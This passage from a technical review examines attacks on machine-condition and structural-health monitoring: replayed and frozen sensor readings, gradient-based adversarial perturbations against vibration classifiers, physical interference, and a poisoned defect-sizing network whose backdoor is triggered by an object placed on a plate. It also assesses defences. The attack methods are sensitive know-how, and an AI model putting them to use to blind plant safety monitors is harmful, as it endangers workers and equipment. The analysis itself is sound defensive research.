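Most work on watermarking assumes a linear process that doesn't change over time, and few machine tools behave like that. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends calculations of how much a watermark degrades control and how well it reveals replays to nonlinear processes, without requiring a new controller or detector. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train a program that keeps the watermark weak in normal operation and strengthens it when a replay seems likely.

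They first tested the adaptive watermark on a software emulator of a commercial machine-tool controller. Halfway through each run, the attacker began replaying old position readings while reversing the commands to the machine. Without a watermark, this attack would have been undetectable. With the adaptive watermark, the first alarm came about one time step after the replay started.

The program's behaviour depends heavily on the reward. A version trained only to detect attacks raised the alarm immediately, but in normal operation it disturbed the machine's motion about 100 times as much as the full version. A version trained only to save energy took 34 steps on average to raise the alarm. Halving the maximum strength of the signal raised the average delay from about one step to 18, with wide variation between training runs. The result is therefore sensitive to a limit that each plant would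 have to set for itself.

The second test simulated a mass on a nonlinear spring with a damper, a common simplified model of a machine's flexible parts. The noise had more extreme values than Gaussian noise, and the adaptive watermark again struck a better balance than fixed ones. In the third test, on a real stepper motor, the detector identified the attack with certainty within five samples. This is the best evidence that the method works outside simulation, but it comes from a single small motor, and the comparison with older watermark designs for that motor used an emulator. Aftabi and colleagues say that each process needs its own tuning and enough data from normal operation to build a simulator.

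All three tests checked controlled position or motion, not a vibration diagnosis. A watermark has to be added to a control command, so it can't be used on a pump that runs at fixed speed from the mains. An adjustable-speed drive could vary the speed slightly and check that the vibration changes with it. But even small speed changes can cause errors in a diagnosis model, as Wheat and colleagues found with large changes.

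Watermarking also does not detect other falsifications. If an intruder adds a small error to the live reading, the reading still contains the response to the secret signal. The cumulative sum might catch this error, unless the error is consistent with the model in the sense of Liu and colleagues.

### Learned detectors and falsified readings

Many plants have no written equations describing their process. Engineers can instead train a detector on readings from normal operation and have it flag unusual ones. In *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Erba (2023) tested how well such detectors perform when an intruder disturbs the process and falsifies the readings to hide the disturbance.

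The main tests used a dataset of 43 signals from a water-distribution network. Erba measured the recall of six published detectors, which is the share of anomalous samples that each one flags. The autoregressive detector predicts each value of one sensor from the previous 20. PASAD measures how far one sensor's recent values lie from the centre of its normal pattern. SFIG learns rules that always hold in normal operation. The other three are autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal readings and reproduce abnormal ones less accurately.

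In one falsification, the intruder froze the readings at their last value before the anomaly. In another, the intruder replayed old normal readings in shuffled order. Both methods are crude and require no knowledge of the detector.

| Detector | Recall, readings not falsified | Frozen readings | Shuffled old readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, one sensor | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| PASAD, one sensor | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
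| SFIG | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Autoencoder, fully connected | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder, recurrent | 0.63 | 0.003 | 0.37 |
| Autoencoder, convolutional | 0.70 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Erba's combined detector | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each of the six published designs had a recall below 0.03 under the falsification that affected it most. The failures follow from what each detector measures. A constant is the easiest signal to predict, so frozen readings leave the autoregressive detector with almost no residual, and its cumulative sums fall to zero. Shuffled readings jump in ways no tank level could, but each value is normal, so the pattern stays near PASAD's centre.

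Falsifying only some of the sensors to conceal an anomaly often made detection easier. Against an autoencoder with an original recall of 0.60, replaying all 43 signals in order reduced recall to zero, and replaying 40 reduced it to 0.25. Replaying 25 raised recall to 0.94, because the old readings contradicted the live ones.

This protection is unreliable. When the intruder replayed readings from only the sensors connected to one controller, recall fell to 0.36. On a second water-distribution dataset, replaying three well-chosen signals out of 82 reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.40. SFIG did worst, with recall falling to about 0.01 when the intruder controlled just four of the 43 signals.

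The combined detector in the last row uses two checks, either of which can raise the alarm. For the first, Erba fitted a linear physical model of the network to normal data, with seven tank levels as outputs and 24 other signals as inputs, and applied a cumulative sum to its residuals. The second looks for sensors whose readings vary less than usual. The two complement each other, since the physical model flagged all the shuffled readings while the check on variation flagged none. On the original anomalies, however, the physical model alone had a recall of only 0.18, which suggests that a fitted linear model misses many anomalies when nobody tampers with the data.

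The detector had a false-alarm rate of about 1%, which is roughly one false alarm a day because the dataset has one sample every 15 minutes. At the same rate, monitoring that made a decision every second would produce hundreds of false alarms a day, so it would need a stricter threshold.

A complete replay in the original order remains a problem even for the combined detector, because the replayed readings are consistent with the physics and vary by the usual amount. The combined detector's recall dropped faster than that of the autoencoders once the intruder controlled 30 or more signals. Erba also did not test the combined design against attackers who know how it works, arguing that earlier research had shown that defenders can at best delay such attackers or limit the harm they do.

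## Perturbations computed in software against vibration models

An intruder can freeze or replay readings, as in Erba's tests, without knowing anything about the model that receives them. An intruder who knows the model can calculate a perturbation that exploits its weaknesses while leaving much of the signal intact. Most published attacks on vibration classifiers are calculated this way. They alter numbers in a file, so they test only m, the change made after digitisation.

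### Two ways of following the gradient

A network learns by lowering its loss J, a number that grows as its answer moves away from the correct label y. Training software computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how J would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights θ. The same software can compute how J would respond to a small change in each sample of the input x. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this second gradient. It moves every sample by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

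$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the desired label in place of y and reverses the sign.

Small changes are effective because they all shift the model's output in the same direction. In the linear model from earlier, with 2,048 weights of equal size, FGSM shifts the sum about 45 times as far as random changes of the same size typically would.

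Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted input, usually one in which no sample differs from the original by more than ε. PGD can follow bends in the model's decision boundary that a single large step would miss, so it is normally the stronger method for the same ε.

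Both methods require the attacker to know the model's weights and be able to overwrite its input. Chen and Yan also computed a separate perturbation for every window, so an attacker on a live system would have to intercept each 0.17-second window, compute its perturbation and write the result back before the model read it.

### Bearing classifiers and the size of the change

Chen and Yan attacked six networks trained on Case Western recordings, which Ding and Jia still described in 2026 as a widely adopted benchmark. The data had ten classes with 1,000 windows each. One class was healthy, and the other nine combined three fault locations with three fault sizes. All six networks were at least 99.43% accurate on the test windows. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded. WDCNN is a convolutional network with wide filters in its first layer.

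| Network | Any wrong label, FGSM | Any wrong label, PGD | Chosen label, FGSM | Chosen label, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDCNN | 97.50% | 99.90% | 15.85% | 29.55% |
| LeNet | 79.95% | 99.95% | 0.05% | 9.95% |
| DRN | 92.25% | 95.20% | 20.30% | 31.25% |
| AlexNet | 65.80% | 96.40% | 12.75% | 96.50% |
| CNN1d | 85.55% | 94.25% | 19.45% | 0% |
| BiLSTM | 81.45% | 92.15% | 1.35% | 5.45% |

On Chen and Yan's logarithmic scale, an attack cost of C means that the perturbation's energy is 10^(−C) times the signal's. FGSM's attack cost on WDCNN was 1.72, or 1.9% of the signal's energy and 14% of its amplitude. PGD's was 0.73 in the untargeted attack, or 19% of the energy and 43% of the amplitude. PGD therefore used about ten times as much energy as FGSM, so a better search can't explain all of its higher success rate. PGD, as Chen and Yan describe it, keeps the altered signal between 0 and 1 but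 doesn't limit its distance from the original.

A change of 43% in amplitude is hard to call small, and the rescaling probably makes it look smaller than it was. Suppose that a vibration window fills the range from 0 to 1, is centred on 0.5 and has an RMS of about one-seventh of its range, which is typical of Gaussian noise in a window this long. The average energy per sample is then

$$0.5^2 + \left(\tfrac17\right)^2 \approx 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27$$

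and only about 7.5% of it comes from vibration. The rest is the constant offset. If Chen and Yan computed the cost on these rescaled signals, the PGD perturbation had about two and a half times the power of the vibration, a signal-to-noise ratio of −4 dB. The FGSM perturbation had about a quarter of the vibration's power (6 dB). A spiky fault signal has a smaller RMS for the same range, so the true ratios for faulty bearings would be worse still.

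At −4 dB, Ding and Jia's network still classified 92.5% of windows correctly under random noise. The comparison favors their network, which had trained on noisy data, and Chen and Yan report no control test with random noise of equal energy. Still, the gap between error rates of 7.5% and 99.9% suggests that the shape of the perturbation mattered a great deal. The experiment doesn't establish that an imperceptible change is enough.

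Forcing the model to output a chosen label was much harder. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models* that a targeted attack needs a larger perturbation because there is less room to move an example towards one particular label. For a plant, the most important target label is "healthy". Chen and Yan found it easy to get one fault misclassified as another, but they expected few faulty windows to pass as healthy because some fault classes look clearly different from normal. In the untargeted attacks, the wrong labels clustered in four of the fault classes. A technician who receives the wrong fault size or location will probably still inspect the bearing.

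The low targeted success rates are not good evidence of robustness. On CNN1d, PGD never succeeded, while FGSM succeeded in 19.45% of attempts, even though PGD used about five times the energy. An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step attack with a smaller budget, so PGD was most likely badly tuned, and a better version might well raise the other rates too.

### One transformation for a whole structure

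An attacker who had to solve a new optimisation for every window would need fast access to the data. Champneys and colleagues avoided repeating the optimisation by training a second network that alters any input it receives.

The structure was a model of a three-storey building, tested at Los Alamos National Laboratory with a shaker that moved its base. A bumper between the second and third storeys simulated damage, and a smaller gap represented worse damage. The dataset has 1,700 recordings, 100 for each of 17 states, of which nine are undamaged and eight damaged. Some of the undamaged states have extra mass or a less stiff column, so a classifier has to distinguish harmless variation from damage.

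The classifier's input was 1,640 numbers describing how strongly the structure responded at each frequency, rather than the acceleration itself. A small network with 16 hidden units learned to recognise the states. On 500 recordings not used in training, it was 98.6% accurate and missed no damage.

The attacking network first learned to copy its input unchanged. Champneys and colleagues then connected it to the classifier and trained it further to minimise

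$$J = (\text{classifier's distance from the false label}) + \lambda\,(\text{mean squared change to the input})$$

with λ = 1. The false label was the undisturbed normal state for damaged examples and a severely damaged one for healthy examples. Champneys and colleagues summarise the result as a transformation that misleads the classifier on every example. The detailed results contain one exception: a single damaged example in the held-out set kept a damage label. All the other damaged examples passed as healthy, and every healthy one raised an alarm.

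Champneys and colleagues give no figure for the size of the changes. The second term of J discourages large changes but sets no upper limit. They judged similarity by eye, and accepted an altered example if its frequency plot looked more like its true class than the false one. Healthy examples altered to cause false alarms were almost indistinguishable from the originals. When damaged examples were altered to pass as healthy, which is more dangerous, the curves fluctuated by a visibly different amount. An engineer who compared such a curve with older ones from the same structure might notice the difference.

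The attacker in this experiment also had the classifier's weights and training data, and could change the 1,640 numbers after the software had computed them. An intruder who could alter only the raw recordings would have to find waveforms that produced the desired numbers.

Champneys and colleagues tried a second attack without the model's weights. They compressed each input to ten numbers and searched for a transformation of those numbers that changed the label. The search tried 100 candidates in each of 100 rounds and was run ten times, so it scored up to 100,000 transformations, each on a set of examples. A limit on the number of queries would stop such a search. The attack still misled the classifier in almost every case, but the altered plots looked more like the false class than the true one. An engineer shown only the altered plot would presumably make the same mistake as the classifier,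 much as with a replay. The researchers did find some convincing plots by tuning the attack to single examples and picking the best results.

### Bearing features and engine life

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (2021) applies FGSM to the bearing features used by several kinds of diagnosis model. Some of these models, such as decision trees, have no gradient, so the attack computes one from a substitute network. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, fell most for quadratic discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, and by only 0.01 for a support vector machine. A random forest labelled many healthy examples as ball faults, but a decision tree and a small neural network recognised all the healthy ones. These differences may partly reflect how closely each model resembles the substitute,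 so they don't reliably rank the models by robustness.

Prognostic models predict how long a machine will last. *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning* (Zhou, Canady and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on two kinds of network that used simulated jet-engine data. The readings were temperatures, pressures and speeds rather than vibration. The attacker knew the model and could change any of the 21 sensor readings, but not the three control settings.

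| Largest change, as a share of each sensor's range | Accuracy in recognising imminent failure | Average error in remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 13.4 cycles |
| 2% | 55.9% | 47.1 cycles |
| 10% | 2.2% | 73.1 cycles |

The test set was small, since the percentages correspond to whole numbers of engines out of 93, but the effect is much too large to be chance. Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates, and they were also easier to cause. A 2% change produced an average error of 45.9 cycles when the attacker aimed for overestimates and 34.2 cycles when the attacker aimed for underestimates.

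### Attacks on a model the attacker cannot see

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, object that plants usually keep diagnosis models on protected servers, where an attacker can't read the weights. (This is a different team from the one behind *LSR-Net*.) They used a transfer attack, computing perturbations on one network and testing them on another. Besides raising the first network's loss, their method moves the signal's spectrum towards the average spectrum of a different machine state. They reason that every competent classifier must rely on those spectral differences, whatever its design.

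They tested six network designs on Case Western recordings and on recordings from their own rig at Dongguk University, with four states in each dataset. On average, their spectral method lowered F1 scores more than existing attacks did, by about 13 percentage points on the Case Western data and 19 on the Dongguk data. When the attacker knew only the WDCNN network and aimed for a chosen false label, ordinary PGD barely affected the other five networks on the Case Western data, and their F1 scores stayed at or above 0.997. The spectral method lowered those scores to between 0.68 and 0.93.

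WDCNN itself is much more vulnerable when the attacker knows its weights. Chen and Yan, who knew them, made it misclassify signals in 99.9% of untargeted attempts. When Lee and colleagues ran untargeted attacks through other networks, its F1 score on the Case Western data stayed between 0.78 and 0.93. The two experiments used different classes and perturbation sizes, so we can't tell from them exactly how much knowing the weights matters.

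An attacker who guesses a model's design well can do almost as much damage as one who has its weights. Two of the six networks differ mainly in the type of memory cell they use. Plain PGD computed on one lowered the other's F1 score to 0.09 on the Case Western data and to zero on the Dongguk data, further than the spectral method did.

These changes are not tiny either. Lee and colleagues scale signals from −1 to 1 and set ε to 0.1. If this limit applies to each sample, as is usual, and the RMS is again one-seventh of the range, the perturbation can reach about a third of the vibration's RMS, or 9 dB below it. They report no visible difference in the waveform. The "black-box" attacker also has labelled recordings from the same dataset as the target, and an outsider may find these recordings as hard to get as the weights.

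In 2023, Ba Nabila, Viegas and colleagues compared adversarial sound with ordinary noise in *A Generative Adversarial Network-based Attack for Audio-based Condition Monitoring Systems*. Chen and Yan made no such comparison for vibration. The three networks tested used sound to detect broken drone propellers. Ordinary noise lowered their F-measure from about 0.96 to 0.90, and adversarial sound generated without knowledge of the networks lowered it to between 0.56 and 0.78. Here too, the attacker needed recordings of the machine both intact and broken.

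### False inputs to a nuclear digital twin

A digital twin is a software model that runs alongside a plant and uses its sensor readings to estimate quantities that can't be measured directly. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, attacked four networks that predict pressure and flow throughout a simulated heat exchanger. The networks' 102 inputs are the coolant's speed and temperature at the inlet and the heat arriving at 100 points along the wall. On clean data, the networks' errors were 1.3–1.5%.

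The attacker could query a network but not see inside it. An evolutionary search chose which inputs to replace and kept every new value within one standard deviation of that input's average. The largest errors ranged from 37% to 63%, depending on the network. Replacing one input caused an error above 30% in 9–25% of test cases. Replacing three did so in 13% of cases for the most resistant network and 94.5% for the weakest. An attack took about two minutes. The published settings imply around 6,000 queries for one input or 18,000 for three.

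Roy and colleagues relate these differences to how evenly a network's sensitivity is spread over its inputs. If s_i is the effect of a small change in input i on the whole output, the effective number of sensitive inputs is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The measure equals 1 if a single input has all the influence and 102 if all inputs have equal influence. The weakest network scored about 4. Two others scored about 32, so an attacker who could change only a few readings affected them less. The fourth scored about 1 but responded weakly even to its one sensitive input, which limited the damage. By this measure, a vibration model that reads a raw waveform should usually be hard to mislead by changing a few samples, while one that relies on a few features may not be.

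Roy and colleagues measure each of these errors against the network's own prediction from the untouched inputs. A perfect simulator would also predict a different flow if given a higher coolant inlet speed, so part of the measured error is a correct response to a false input. For three of the four networks, every successful single-input attack changed the inlet speed or temperature. This also weakens the control test, in which random replacements succeeded in less than 9% of cases, because a random choice of one input out of 102 picks either of those two only about 2% of the time.

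All the successful single-input attacks passed a standard check for unusual outputs. This is expected, because a false input within the normal range tends to produce a normal-looking output. When the attacker changed three or more inputs, only 0–28% of successful attacks passed.

### Defences, and whether the attacker knew of them

A defence can look strong because researchers tested it only with attacks that weren't designed to get around it. Champneys and colleagues cite distillation, in which a network learns from another network's graded scores instead of hard labels. It worked against several common attacks, but other researchers then designed one that got around it. A test is more informative when the attacker knows the defence and accounts for it when computing the perturbation.

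Chen and Yan's own defence hasn't passed that test. They noticed that AlexNet, the network most open to targeted PGD, lacked a data normalisation step that the more resistant networks had. Adding one made AlexNet harder to fool, and removing it from the others made them easier. The step rescales each value as

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

with an average μ, a spread σ and two learned constants. Once these are fixed, it multiplies the vibration and the perturbation by the same factor γ/σ, so it can't separate them. Any benefit must come from the way the network trains, or from an attack that copes badly with the extra layer. Chen and Yan report no attack adapted to the defence. And WDCNN, which already had normalisation, is the network that untargeted PGD misled 99.9% of the time.

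Adversarial training puts altered examples into the training data with their correct labels. Formally, it looks for the weights that do best against the worst permitted change to each example:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} J(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

Yang and colleagues consider this the most suitable defence for structural monitoring, but note that its protection depends on the attacks and perturbation sizes used in training. They add a term that pulls examples of the same class together inside the network and pushes different classes apart, and they report substantially better robustness than existing defences. Their threat model includes an attacker who knows the trained weights and therefore also knows the defence, which is contained in them.

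Adversarial training needs recordings of damage that it can alter, and Champneys and colleagues expect the shortage of such recordings to limit the method.

Adding random noise in training takes less computation but is less dependable. It raised the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' failure classifier under a 2% attack from 55.9% to 75.3%, but increased the error of their remaining-life predictor under the same attack from 47 to 65 cycles. They did better by also deleting a random share of the readings, using a second network to fill the gaps, and combining several such predictions. This raised the classifier's accuracy under a 10% attack from 2.2% to 66.7%, but lowered its accuracy on clean data from 94.6% to 88.2%. They assume an attacker who knows the predictor and the defence, but don't describe an attack that averages its gradient over the random deletions, as such an attacker normally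 would.

One defence comes with a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. In randomised smoothing, the system classifies many copies of a window, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive that answer, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee is narrow for vibration. Suppose the noise is as strong as the signal and 99% of copies agree. Then R is 2.33 times the signal's RMS, while a window of 2,048 samples has a length of about 45 times its RMS. The protection covers perturbations of up to 5% of the signal's amplitude, or 26 dB below it. All the perturbation sizes worked out above for bearing data are larger. Yang and colleagues also object that smoothing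 lowers accuracy.

The best test against an informed attacker comes from outside vibration sensing. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, in *Noise, Why Can’t You Bend?* (2026), built a detector for systems that recognise human movement from WiFi signals. It estimates the noise in an input, shuffles that noise at random and compares the classifier's responses to the original and shuffled versions. Ordinary noise has much the same effect after shuffling, but a computed perturbation stops working because it depends on the exact arrangement of its values.

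Across two WiFi datasets and four attacks, the detector's AUROC was between 0.936 and 1. At a threshold with less than 1% false alarms, it caught only 45% of the FGSM perturbations on one dataset, but at least 84% of those from the other attacks. Shahriar and colleagues then tested an attacker who had full knowledge of the detector and tried to evade it. The more weight the attack put on evasion, the less often it misled the classifier, and the detector still caught nearly all the attacks that misled it. They left out attacks that need thousands of queries, which they consider too slow for live WiFi sensing. Machine diagnosis often allows more time, so such attacks may be practical there.

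The detector also worked on chest X-rays and speech, but Shahriar and colleagues did not test it on vibration. Impacts from a pitted bearing are short and regular. If the detector mistook them for noise, shuffling would destroy that regularity and might make a real fault look like an attack. False alarms would also matter, because at 12,000 samples a second a monitor processes about 21,000 windows of 2,048 samples an hour. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 210 false alarms an hour unless the system combined its decisions over time.

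Roy and colleagues suggest running several networks of different designs and comparing their answers. In their tests, a perturbation computed against one network usually failed against the others, with transfer rates of 2–36%. They have not tested the networks together, and an attacker who knew all the networks could search for a perturbation that misleads every one. The designs would also have to differ substantially, because the two related networks that Lee and colleagues tested had almost the same weaknesses.

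## Physical changes that mislead a learned model

The perturbations that researchers computed against vibration models required logical access, the term *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin, 2024) uses for the ability to modify the classifier's input directly. An attacker with physical access alone can change only the sensor's surroundings. In the shorthand r = Q(g(s + f) + n) + m, an attacker with logical access can choose m freely, while one with only physical access can cause f or n but must accept whatever effect reaches the data.

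PNNL, a US national laboratory, also considers attacks easy to create when the attacker can modify a recording, and harder when they have to interfere with the data during collection. Several attacks on speech recognition compute a perturbation from a recording and then add it to that recording, which isn't possible with a sound or vibration that hasn't happened yet.

### On the way to the sensor

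Suppose a source shakes a machine's frame some distance from the sensor. The structure between them carries some frequencies well and others badly. If X(ν) is the source's vibration at frequency ν and H(ν) is the share that gets through, the sensor receives H(ν)X(ν). To deliver a chosen perturbation D(ν), the source must therefore produce

$$X(\nu) = \frac{D(\nu)}{H(\nu)}$$

If only 1% of the vibration amplitude at some frequency reaches the sensor, the source has to vibrate at 100 times the amplitude the perturbation needs there. H also changes when someone tightens a bolt or the machine warms up, so a perturbation fitted to the machine yesterday may reach the sensor distorted today.

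Timing is a separate problem. If a tone arrives τ seconds late at a linear model that reads the raw waveform, its intended effect shrinks by a factor of

$$\cos(2\pi\nu\tau)$$

At 1,000 Hz, a delay of a quarter of a millisecond, or three samples on the Case Western recorder, removes the effect, and a delay of half a millisecond reverses it. An attacker who doesn't know when each window starts gets a random delay, so the effect averages to zero. A model that uses only the strength of each frequency is less sensitive to the delay, since a steady tone is equally strong whenever it starts.

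White noise matters less. It is a weak attack and a weak defence because noise with an RMS of σ typically moves a window only about σ towards or away from a linear model's boundary. A perturbation that only just reaches the boundary will fail half the time in fresh noise, because the noise is as likely to push the score back as forward. But an extra 2σ of perturbation raises the success rate to about 98%. If the noise is as strong as the signal, the signal in a window of 2,048 samples has a length of about 45σ, so the extra perturbation is only about 4% of the signal's amplitude.

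### A simulated source in open water

Bassett's team simulated a submarine trying to pass an underwater microphone. A classifier listens for the submarine, while a second sound source tries to make the classifier miss it. The sound pressure u obeys the wave equation

$$u_{tt} = c^2\,(u_{xx} + u_{yy}) + q$$

The subscripts mark second derivatives in time t and in the two directions x and y, c is the speed of sound, and q is the sound that the submarine and the interfering source add. The interfering sound takes about 46 milliseconds to travel 71 metres to the microphone, so it can't affect anything recorded before it arrives, and it weakens on the way. Only the source's waveform can be chosen, and the water determines how that waveform changes by the time it reaches the microphone. A further condition limits the source to frequencies that a real loudspeaker could emit.

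Bassett and colleagues retrained three image-recognition networks to classify spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. Their simple task was to label low tones as a submarine and higher tones as no submarine. Without interference, the networks classified 95.9–97.8% of 800 noisy recordings correctly. With interference, two networks got every recording wrong and the third got one right. The interfering sound had about a tenth of the submarine's amplitude in one example and about a twentieth in another. In the second example, the source couldn't emit a tone low enough to cancel the submarine's, but its sound at other frequencies still changed the label.

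The mild physical constraints help explain the result. The simulation left out reflections from the seabed and surface, and an attacker who knows the distances can easily allow for the sound's delay and weakening. The loudspeaker condition excluded only about the lowest 3% of the frequencies that the simulation could represent, so the attacker still controlled most of the independent patterns in a recording. By the √(d/m) relation of Fawzi and colleagues, this is almost as effective as editing the file directly.

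The attacker also knew the networks' weights, everyone's position and the sound the submarine would make. Every recording contained background noise, but the team computed a new perturbation for each one, so the attacker in effect knew the noise in advance. The team did not compare results with and without noise, so the simulation doesn't show how well noise protects a classifier. They left it to future work to find perturbations that work regardless of the noise.

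A machine would probably constrain an attacker more than open water does. Vibration reflects at joints and edges, so H has peaks and dips that the attacker would have to measure on that machine. A second sensor would help the defender, because the structure fixes the relation between what the two sensors receive, and the same source waveform would have to produce a suitable perturbation at both.

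### Five interventions on a working fan

*Exposing Vulnerabilities* (Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from a real factory. The team made five changes to one of ten centrifugal fans at a fibre plant in Greece during scheduled production stops. Four networks then classified the fan's condition as normal, bearing fault, impeller imbalance or support cracking. Their inputs, logged once a minute, were four summaries of the vibration, plus motor speed, temperature and current.

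The table shows the most frequent answer of ResNet50-1D, the network that coped best by the researchers' own measure.

| Intervention | Term changed | Most frequent answer | Was the answer reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor moved about 5 mm and turned about 15° | g | Normal, 50.4% | Yes, the fan itself had not changed |
| Motor foot loosened | s | Support cracking, 66.9% | Partly, since the support was loose |
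| New bearing fitted to a worn shaft | s | Normal, 68.7% | No, the fit was defective |
| Bearing cap loosened | s | Bearing fault, 61.2% | Partly, since the problem was at the bearing |
| Small weight added to the impeller | s | Impeller imbalance, 89.3% | Yes, the impeller was unbalanced |

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues define physical adversarial attacks as "deliberate or accidental mechanical interventions" that alter the hardware or the sensor set-up. This definition is too broad for judging adversarial attacks, though it suits a maintenance manager, who has to deal with a badly mounted sensor whether or not anyone meant harm. Four of the interventions changed how the machine actually moved, so the readings were correct and contained no perturbation in the sense used here. The researchers also chose interventions that would resemble the fan's recurring faults, rather than searching for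 changes that would exploit a weakness in the networks. It is therefore unsurprising that the networks often classified the readings as those faults.

They also report no accuracy under the interventions, because none of the five had a correct label among the four classes. The networks' accuracy of 97.3–97.8% comes from an earlier test on ordinary faults. For the interventions, they introduce a "mean confusion impact index":

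$$\text{MCII} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j C_{ij}$$

C_ij is the share of answers with label j under intervention i, and n is the number of interventions. The index is the average share of the most frequent answer. It was 67.3% for ResNet50-1D and up to 71.7% for the other three. With four labels, a network that answered at random would score about 25%, and one that correctly reported imbalance every time would score 100% on the added weight. The index measures how consistently a network answers, so a high score doesn't mean the answers were wrong.

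The network classified the defective bearing fit as normal more than two-thirds of the time, missing a fault that could matter in service. After someone moved only the sensor, the network classified the change as support cracking 35.8% of the time, a false alarm that could send a technician to inspect a sound structure.

As a defence, the team kept most of ResNet50-1D and retrained its final stage with labelled examples of the five interventions. The best version, which used a random forest, reached 96.53% accuracy on faults and interventions together. The data therefore contain enough information to tell the interventions from the faults. But each intervention took place once, on one fan, so the test can't show whether the retrained model would recognise a sensor misplaced in a different way.

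### An object on a metal plate

A backdoor avoids some of the difficulty of delivering a computed pattern. The attacker poisons a model during training so that it behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. If the trigger is a physical object, the attacker can train the model to respond to whatever effect the object has on the signal.

CEA-List's *SHM* (2026) describes an experiment in which an object placed on a metal plate made a poisoned neural network treat a critical defect as harmless. The network estimated the position and size of a defect from piezoelectric sensor recordings of guided waves, which are vibrations that travel along the plate. The attack succeeded in over 80% of physical trials and over 90% of digital ones, while the network behaved normally on ordinary data. The French research institute where the experiment took place considers it the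 first of its kind in the world.

Success rates varied much more in the team's first results. *Deceiving Defect Detection*, a set of slides from September 2025, reported rates of 85.7–98.2% for digital triggers but only 51.8% for the physical object. An attack counted as successful if the network estimated the defect's radius at less than 1 mm, the threshold below which nobody would intervene. The unpoisoned network's average radius error was larger than that, at 1.51 mm, so it might have estimated some small defects at less than 1 mm even without an attack.

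The slides explain the gap between digital and physical success by the way the object and the defect affect each other's signals. If r₀ is the reading from a bare, undamaged plate, the reading with both present is

$$r = r_0 + \Delta_{\text{defect}} + \Delta_{\text{object}} + \Delta_{\text{interaction}}$$

A trigger written into the data has no interaction term, so it looks the same whatever the defect. On the plate, waves sometimes meet the defect before they reach the object, or the object before they reach the defect, so the interaction changes from one defect to another. The interaction also made training harder, and the poisoned network estimated defect sizes slightly less accurately on ordinary data. A careful acceptance test might reveal this loss of accuracy.

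In image recognition, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that backdoors became far less effective when the trigger's appearance or position differed from those used in training.

In its 2026 account, CEA-List does not explain how the physical success rate rose from 51.8% to over 80%, or how many trials the new figure covers. The institute planned to submit a paper with the full results.

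The attacker needs access first to the model's training and later to the structure. In the 2025 version, the researchers used as many poisoned examples as clean ones and also changed the training objective, so their attacker controlled the training itself. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports successful digital backdoors with less poisoned data, 10–40% in its tests. Altering even 10% of a training set unnoticed would be hard, unless the plant buys its model or data from a supplier it can't check.

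Controlling where training data come from would therefore block this attack before anyone put an object on the structure. The CEA-List team also found it fairly easy to tell whether a model contained a digital backdoor, although their check relied on strong assumptions. They are still developing defences against the physical version.

### Radio interference with muscle signals

Muscle sensors are comparable to vibration sensors because they also record a small, noisy waveform for a network to classify. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-Based Gesture Recognition Networks* (Xie, 2025) studies an armband that recognises hand gestures from the muscles' electrical activity. The attacker, who has full knowledge of the network, computes a perturbation in software and delivers it by radio through the armband's wiring (n in the shorthand).

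The radio attacker doesn't know when the wearer will move, so a perturbation fitted to one moment in a gesture will usually miss that moment. Xie instead used a disturbance with a steady spectrum, which doesn't depend on exact timing. Xie reports that adding short pulses partly synchronised with the gesture lowered accuracy by a further 10–15 percentage points, which gives some idea of how much not knowing the timing weakens the attack.

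| Interference, from one metre away | Accuracy | Attacker's chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | not applicable |
| Random noise | 75.2% | 1.1% |
| Fixed pattern, not computed against the network | 71.2% | 5.4% |
| Perturbation computed against the network | 58.3% | 25.2% |

Random noise alone lowered accuracy by more than half as much, so much of the damage apparently came from the interference itself. The computed shape mattered more for producing a particular wrong answer. At three metres, accuracy recovered to 86.4%. Earlier software attacks cited by Xie had reduced the accuracy of muscle-signal classifiers from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

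It is harder to tell what Xie measured. Xie computed the perturbations and presents the accuracies as laboratory measurements with a real transmitter and armband. But it attributes the gestures to an existing dataset and doesn't give the number of participants. Radio waves can't alter a finished recording, so either someone repeated the dataset's gestures live or software added the interference to the recordings.

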